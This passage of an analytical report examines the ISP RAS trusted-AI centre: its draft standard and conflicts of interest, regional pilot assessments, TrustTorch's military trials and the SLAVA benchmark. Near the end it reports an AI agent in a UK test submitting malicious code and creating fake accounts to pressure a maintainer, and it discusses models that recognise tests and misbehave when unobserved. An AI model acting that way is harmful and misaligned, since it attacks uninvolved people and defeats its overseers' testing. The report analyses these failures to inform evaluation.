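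The register is the closest thing to Avetisyan's repository. In May 2025, Padaryan presented it as a possible future source of training data, and the secure-development group planned to build a software pipeline for testing products for the register. The group had 23 member organisations by then, including the ministry, the bank VTB and several competing security companies. It planned to choose the tools by July 2025, try the pipeline at ISP RAS in August, draft guidelines in November and install the pipeline on the testing group's equipment in December. It is unclear how much of this it finished on time.

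The Consortium has also tried its approach on systems that regional governments use. The ministry's A. M. Shoitov set out the procedure in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* ("The security of artificial intelligence", May 2025). There were three pilot regions:

- Novosibirsk Region put forward a voice self-service system that recognises speech.
- Sakhalin Region offered a system that recognises video images from its facilities.
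- Tatarstan had two systems, one that recognises farmland in photographs and a generative model called GosPrompt.

In Tatarstan's case, the regional government would first sign a contract and a confidentiality agreement. Its officials would then fill in the Consortium's questionnaire about the farmland system, with help if they had questions. The answers would lead to a list of possible weaknesses and a threat model, which sets out who might attack the system and how. The threat model might include someone altering training photographs so that abandoned land appears cultivated.

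Next, Tatarstan would send the system to a testing range (a separate environment for trying out attacks) or give the testers access to it. The tests might reveal threats that the questionnaire had missed. The Consortium would then recommend ways to reduce the risks, and where no solution existed it would develop and test one. It would work with the region to examine how the proposed measures affected the system's quality, cost and timetable. The intended final product is a set of draft documents for moving state and municipal systems to trusted AI.

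The questionnaire may be the weak point, because a region that bought its model from a contractor may know little about the training data, and testers who start from an incomplete description may look for the wrong attacks. The published plan describes the procedure but gives no results from the three regions, so the pilots are not yet evidence that the procedure makes a system safer.

The outcome of an assessment also depends on which threat list the assessor uses. FSTEC's list had five entries for AI, numbers 218 to 222, which it was revising and extending in early 2025. Gazinformservice had prepared a list of 61 threats with 141 available solutions, and Sberbank's had 70 threats. Some of the difference may arise because the longer lists divide the same dangers more finely. Until the organisations agree on a list, two careful assessors could check the same system for different threats.

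### Whether rules should wait for tools

Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov argue that requirements for trusted AI must be based on existing technology. Without giving examples, they say that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation and other legal initiatives that lack clear criteria and means of checking. They want tools for checking datasets, models and the surrounding software to be available before rules require the checks.

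Much of this is sensible. If a law requires a model to be "secure" without defining the term, developers cannot know when their work is finished, and inspectors may disagree about the result. A vague rule may also favour companies that are good at paperwork over those that build safer models.

The history of ordinary software only partly supports the argument. Avetisyan begins that history with American work on the Common Criteria security standards in 1999 and Microsoft's published development cycle in 2004, and says that tools appeared in response to the growing body of rules. If so, rules can create demand for tools that do not yet exist. But ISP RAS began its own work in 2002, 14 years before Russia adopted its first standard for secure development, so in Russia some of the tools came first.

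Tools also cannot perform every useful check. Basharin's testing method has 117 requirements across nine stages of a system's life. Basharin estimates that automation can handle 70 to 80 per cent of the work. People must do the rest, which includes modelling threats, deciding whether a data source is lawful, and judging whether enough annotators have labelled the data. The draft AI standard requires written procedures for data and training, and someone has to judge whether they are adequate.

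The argument is therefore a convincing reason to require clear criteria and a competent person or program to apply them, but a less convincing reason to leave out whatever software cannot measure. A tool may also exist without being good enough. In May 2026 the draft standard already called for measures against known attacks, but the centre still had to add its defences against poisoning to the platform.

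### One institute as author and supplier

The argument also serves the interests of its authors' employer, ISP RAS. The institute wrote the draft standard, leads the group that is choosing reference tools, planned to host the trial of the pipeline, and offers its own tools. The May 2026 presentation gives 21 examples of functions that tools could perform on datasets, during training and in testing. It then lists 11 of them, in almost the same words, as functions of tools connected to the Trusted AI Platform. A standard that turned these examples into requirements could bring the institute customers, and the institute asks customers in its licence to pay for further development.

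This does not show that anyone wrote the draft to sell the platform, because an institute that has studied these attacks for years would probably name similar functions even if it had nothing to offer. The risk is that the institute's methods will seem like the natural way to meet a requirement, and equally good ones will have trouble gaining acceptance.

ISP RAS does not appear to have answered this objection directly, but several facts count in its favour. The presentation describes most tools by function and does not require a particular product. Basharin's method lists open-source and commercial options for five classes of check, and none of the commercial ones comes from ISP RAS. Padaryan recommends many outside tools, including Microsoft's Presidio for finding personal data. The secure-development group includes competing companies that have good reason to object to a requirement only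 ISP RAS could meet.

It is also common for suppliers to help write Russian security standards. This brings in expertise that a regulator may lack, but it may still be harmful. A final draft from the same committee, *Системы с конструктивной информационной безопасностью* ("Systems with constructive information security", 2024), lists Kaspersky and ISP RAS as authors alongside the regulator, FSTEC, and FSTEC's research institute. The May 2026 presentation, by contrast, credits the AI draft to ISP RAS alone.

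The requirement to use trusted frameworks is the hardest to defend. The only examples in the presentation are TrustFlow and TrustTorch, both from ISP RAS. Padaryan said in 2025 that the institute had a method for creating new trusted frameworks that it could hand over, which would let competitors make their own. But the same slides describe a plan to gradually replace other open-source tools with trusted versions. The conflict of interest will be manageable if the final standard sets public criteria for a trusted framework and lets an independent laboratory apply them. If ISP RAS decides which frameworks qualify, developers will need its approval to comply with a standard it wrote.

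## What the state uses the work for, and what "trusted" leaves out

The Russian state pays for the centre, and several state bodies also use the institute's software or advice. Many of these ties belong to ISP RAS as a whole and grew out of its older work on code and data, so they do not show that an agency uses the centre's AI tools. These are the main ones, most of them from the institute's 2024 catalogue:

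| State body | Kind of tie | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Economic Development | Funding, through the AI centres grant | The centre |
| Armed forces | Possible supply of TrustTorch | The centre |
| Institute of Psychology, Academy of Sciences | Joint research | The centre |
| RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains officials | Joint research on testing language models | ISP RAS |
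| FSTEC | Regulation, including the draft AI standard | ISP RAS |
| Academy of Cryptography | Regulation, through the Consortium's work on assessment | ISP RAS |
| Advanced Research Foundation | Funding | ISP RAS |
| MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university | Supply of software, joint teaching | ISP RAS |
| Rosfinmonitoring, the agency against money laundering | Agreement for expert advice | ISP RAS |
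| Tatarstan's health system | Trial supply | ISP RAS, through its digital medicine centre |

The Advanced Research Foundation is a state fund for risky research with possible defence uses. ISP RAS lists it as a source of grants but doesn't link it to any project, so the grants may be unrelated to AI. The Academy of Cryptography is a state scientific body that studies codes and ciphers, separate from the Academy of Sciences. It helped ISP RAS found the Consortium, but that is no reason to assume they also do secret work together.

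MGIMO uses a trusted version of Talisman, the institute's platform for collecting and analysing information, to study international relations. In Tatarstan, a neural network for reading electrocardiograms was being tested in the regional cardiology system in 2024 while the institute sought to register it as a medical device.

In a July 2024 article on AI in the humanities and medicine, Avetisyan describes a study with the Institute of Psychology of more than 750,000 posts on the social network VKontakte. The researchers looked for links between people's online behaviour and psychological traits, and published a paper on models that predict personality and cognitive ability from such data. This is open academic work, but someone else could use similar methods to profile people without their consent. Avetisyan lists loss of privacy and mass manipulation among the dangers of AI, but he also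 asks for rules that would let researchers collect open data without hindrance. These aims partly conflict, because a post that anyone can read may still reveal something private about its writer.

### TrustTorch's military trials

ISP RAS announced in 2024 that TrustTorch, its checked version of PyTorch, had passed state trials and had been recommended for supply to the Russian armed forces and for serial production. In Russian military procurement, state trials test a finished product against the customer's technical requirements. A commission then reports the results and may recommend the product, but the decision to adopt it is made separately. "Supply" is the usual term for adopting equipment other than weapons, and serial production of software presumably means issuing identical copies of an approved version.

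The recommendation suggests that someone in the defence establishment wanted a checked library enough to put one through trials. It does not show that the armed forces adopted TrustTorch or that any unit runs it. It is also little evidence of the intended use, because developers can use PyTorch to train a network to read X-rays or to find vehicles in drone footage.

The institute does not say which version of the library passed the trials. If each new version needs fresh trials, military users could still be using an approved version with errors that have already been fixed in the civilian one.

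Avetisyan writes that a commercial user, Kaspersky, built the trusted versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow into version 3.0 of its Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection product.

### Testing language models on history and politics

SLAVA (Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis) tests how language models answer questions about Russia. Eight of its nine authors work at RANEPA and one at ISP RAS. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025) explain in *SLAVA* that the answers to some questions depend on a person's country, religion or culture. They argue that existing tests either avoid such questions or answer them from the researchers' own standpoint, and that most of the text used to train models is not Russian. They hope that tests like theirs will contribute to "the formation of ideological sovereignty".

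The test has about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, politics and geography. More than 88 per cent come from open question banks for the Unified State Exam, which Russian pupils take at the end of school. Specialists wrote the rest, and panels of experts checked them. The researchers treat the education regulator's approval of the exam questions as evidence that the answers are correct. Padaryan and colleagues describe the sources as official and close to Russia's position.

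Experts rated each question's sensitivity from 1 to 3. A level 1 question asks which of four literary works dates from the 1920s or 1930s (the answer is Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita*). Level 2 covers disputed matters, and the example is about social inequality in traditional societies. Level 3 covers subjects on which people hold radically opposed views. The example asks which states had imposed the most sanctions on Russia by 2024, and one of the four choices is the EU countries and the United States. A model trained anywhere would probably pick that answer, so the question is a weak test of ideology. A question about the status of Crimea would distinguish models much better.

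The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends partly on whether the model answers in the right format. One question in RANEPA's *SLAVA OpenData 2800 v1*, the public part of the test, asks what a centre for global environmental problems might study. The correct options are 1, 2 and 6, so the model should write "126". The score for this type of question is the average of three checks: whether the reply matches the correct answer exactly, whether it contains that answer, and whether it differs from it by at most one character.

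The reply "126" passes all three checks and earns full marks. "125" passes only the third and earns a third. "The answer is 126" also earns a third, because it passes only the second. On questions with one correct option, only an exact match counts, so a correct answer inside a sentence earns nothing. The researchers reduced this problem by telling models to answer as briefly as possible, which worked best of the four prompts they tried on 300 questions.

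The tests covered 24 models, and RANEPA reports that the most accurate were from the GigaChat, YandexGPT and Qwen2 families. The first two are Russian, but Qwen2 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a model does not need a Russian developer to do well. The American entrants, which included compressed versions of Google's Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters, are a poor guide to how the best American models of the time would have done.

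GRACE-LLM, a newer system from RANEPA and ISP RAS, generates tests in ten languages and rewords them in more than ten ways while keeping the meaning. It can test over 50 models, and its tests include SLAVA. If a model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, its original score partly reflected luck or memory. Rewording cannot correct a biased answer key, though. Some of the system's 30 or more measures also use other language models as judges, which may themselves be biased.

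### What a high score shows

A model with a high SLAVA score knows the expected answers to Russian exam questions and can give them in the required form. For questions about dates, laws and borders, the score is often a fair measure of accuracy. Even then, some models may have memorised the answers, because most of the questions were already public.

The score is less reliable where the official Russian account conflicts with the evidence, because a model that follows the evidence loses marks. The researchers also score models separately at each level of sensitivity, which helps to locate the problem. But a low score on level 3 could mean that a model lacks knowledge, disagrees with the answer key or refuses to answer.

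The language of a question can also change a model's answer. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) found that three models' agreement with the same political statements varied with the language used. This gives some support to the concern behind SLAVA, but it also means that a model's score on SLAVA's Russian questions may not predict its answers in English or Ukrainian.

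How factual a model is can also depend on the kind of answer requested. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares a base model with three fine-tuned versions on disputed claims about Russia and Ukraine. With prompts for an expert argument, the answers were further from the factual position in Ukrainian than in English, and furthest in Russian. In less structured conversation, however, the model Gemma leaned towards the facts in Russian. SLAVA requires the shortest possible answer, so it would not detect a model that gives the right date and then argues a false case at length.

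Avetisyan argues that technical methods alone are not enough to decide which AI systems to ban, because each society has its own idea of what is unacceptable. That is reasonable for a decision about facial recognition in public places, for example. It is much less convincing for questions of fact, such as what happened in the past, because a government's choices don't change the answers.

RANEPA treats SLAVA as one part of a wider assessment. In their slides, Bolovtsov and Anichkov, two of its authors, use it to test factual knowledge, alongside tests for safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. Padaryan and colleagues also list it among the institute's tools for the AI-specific parts of the draft standard. "Trusted" can therefore include agreement with officially approved answers as well as resistance to attack.

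### Avetisyan's view of narrow AI

AI safety researchers elsewhere also study models that deceive their operators or pursue unintended goals. Avetisyan's 2024 writing suggests why the centre has focused on other problems.

Avetisyan argued early that year that all existing AI is "weak", or narrow. He said it learns from a limited set of data and has no agency, so its faults come mainly from the data. His example was an Amazon recruitment model that favoured men because most of the CVs it was trained on came from men. He wrote that AI that could plan, cope with uncertainty and match human intelligence existed only in theory, because nobody had the methods to build it, and he expected it only in the very distant future.

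In his July article, he added that narrow AI solves only the tasks people have programmed it to solve. He said experts worldwide agreed that strong AI did not exist, and cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after saying that the chatbot LaMDA had a mind. The example does not settle much, because a system can plan without having a mind in that sense, as chess programs do.

His examples of harm fit his view of AI as a tool. Criminals in Hong Kong used AI to fake a video conference and stole 25.6 million dollars. Lawyers suing the airline Avianca relied on ChatGPT and gave a judge court decisions it had invented. Avetisyan did recognise that when more independent systems cause harm, it can be very hard to decide who is responsible.

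The claim that AI solves only the tasks it was programmed for has held up poorly. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The problem had been open since 1991, so no programmer could have supplied the solution. The claim that human-level AI does not exist has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task from its own work. But after two years of such rapid progress, it is hard to defend describing human-level AI as "very distant".

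There is now also evidence of misconduct by AI agents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a test of its knowledge would have missed the problem.

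More recent statements from the Academy show greater concern about AI, though only partly about this kind of behaviour. On 2 December 2026 the news channel Moskva 24 reported Avetisyan's warning that people can no longer trust their senses because of AI, and that approaches to security need rethinking. He probably meant convincing fakes, which are again a case of people misusing a tool. The same channel reported that in September Gennady Krasnikov, the Academy's president, had gone further and proposed that one AI should control the development of another. He also called for closer study of weaknesses in the frameworks behind language models. The centre already studies such weaknesses in TensorFlow and PyTorch.

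### What the centre's tests would miss

None of the tests on the centre's May 2026 road map checks for deception or unintended goals. The road map covers only one platform, so it doesn't list everything the centre's researchers study, but it shows what they planned to give users first.

The work on backdoors comes closest to addressing deception, since a deceptive model, like a backdoored one, might pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when it detects no sign of testing. But an attacker plants a backdoor, often with one fixed trigger, whereas a model could learn to recognise tests from many small clues without anyone intending it. A search for a single trigger would probably miss those clues.

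Robustness tests have a different limitation, which is that they need a correct answer, such as "stop sign", to check whether an attack changes it. An agent that has to get code accepted may succeed honestly or by inventing supporters. The code is accepted either way, so the tester must examine the agent's steps. The platform's tools for auditing logs and controlling a language model's output might help, but Padaryan and colleagues list the log audit as a way to assess simulated attacks on a model.

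The centre still has good reason to start with attacks. Much of its work concerns models that classify images or tables, and these cannot create fake accounts. Tampering is a more immediate danger for them, and engineers can already measure its effect. Avetisyan also argues that technical methods and tools are enough to regulate high-risk systems such as medical devices and driverless cars, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

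The case is weaker for language-model agents, which the draft standard already covers. The standard is meant to set requirements that existing tools can check. The British replays meet much of that requirement, because the testers changed the instructions and measured how often the model attacked. A similar test could be added to the draft's non-functional testing process, which already requires developers to simulate an attacker. Developers would also need to run the agent without an attacker and check how it carried out its task.
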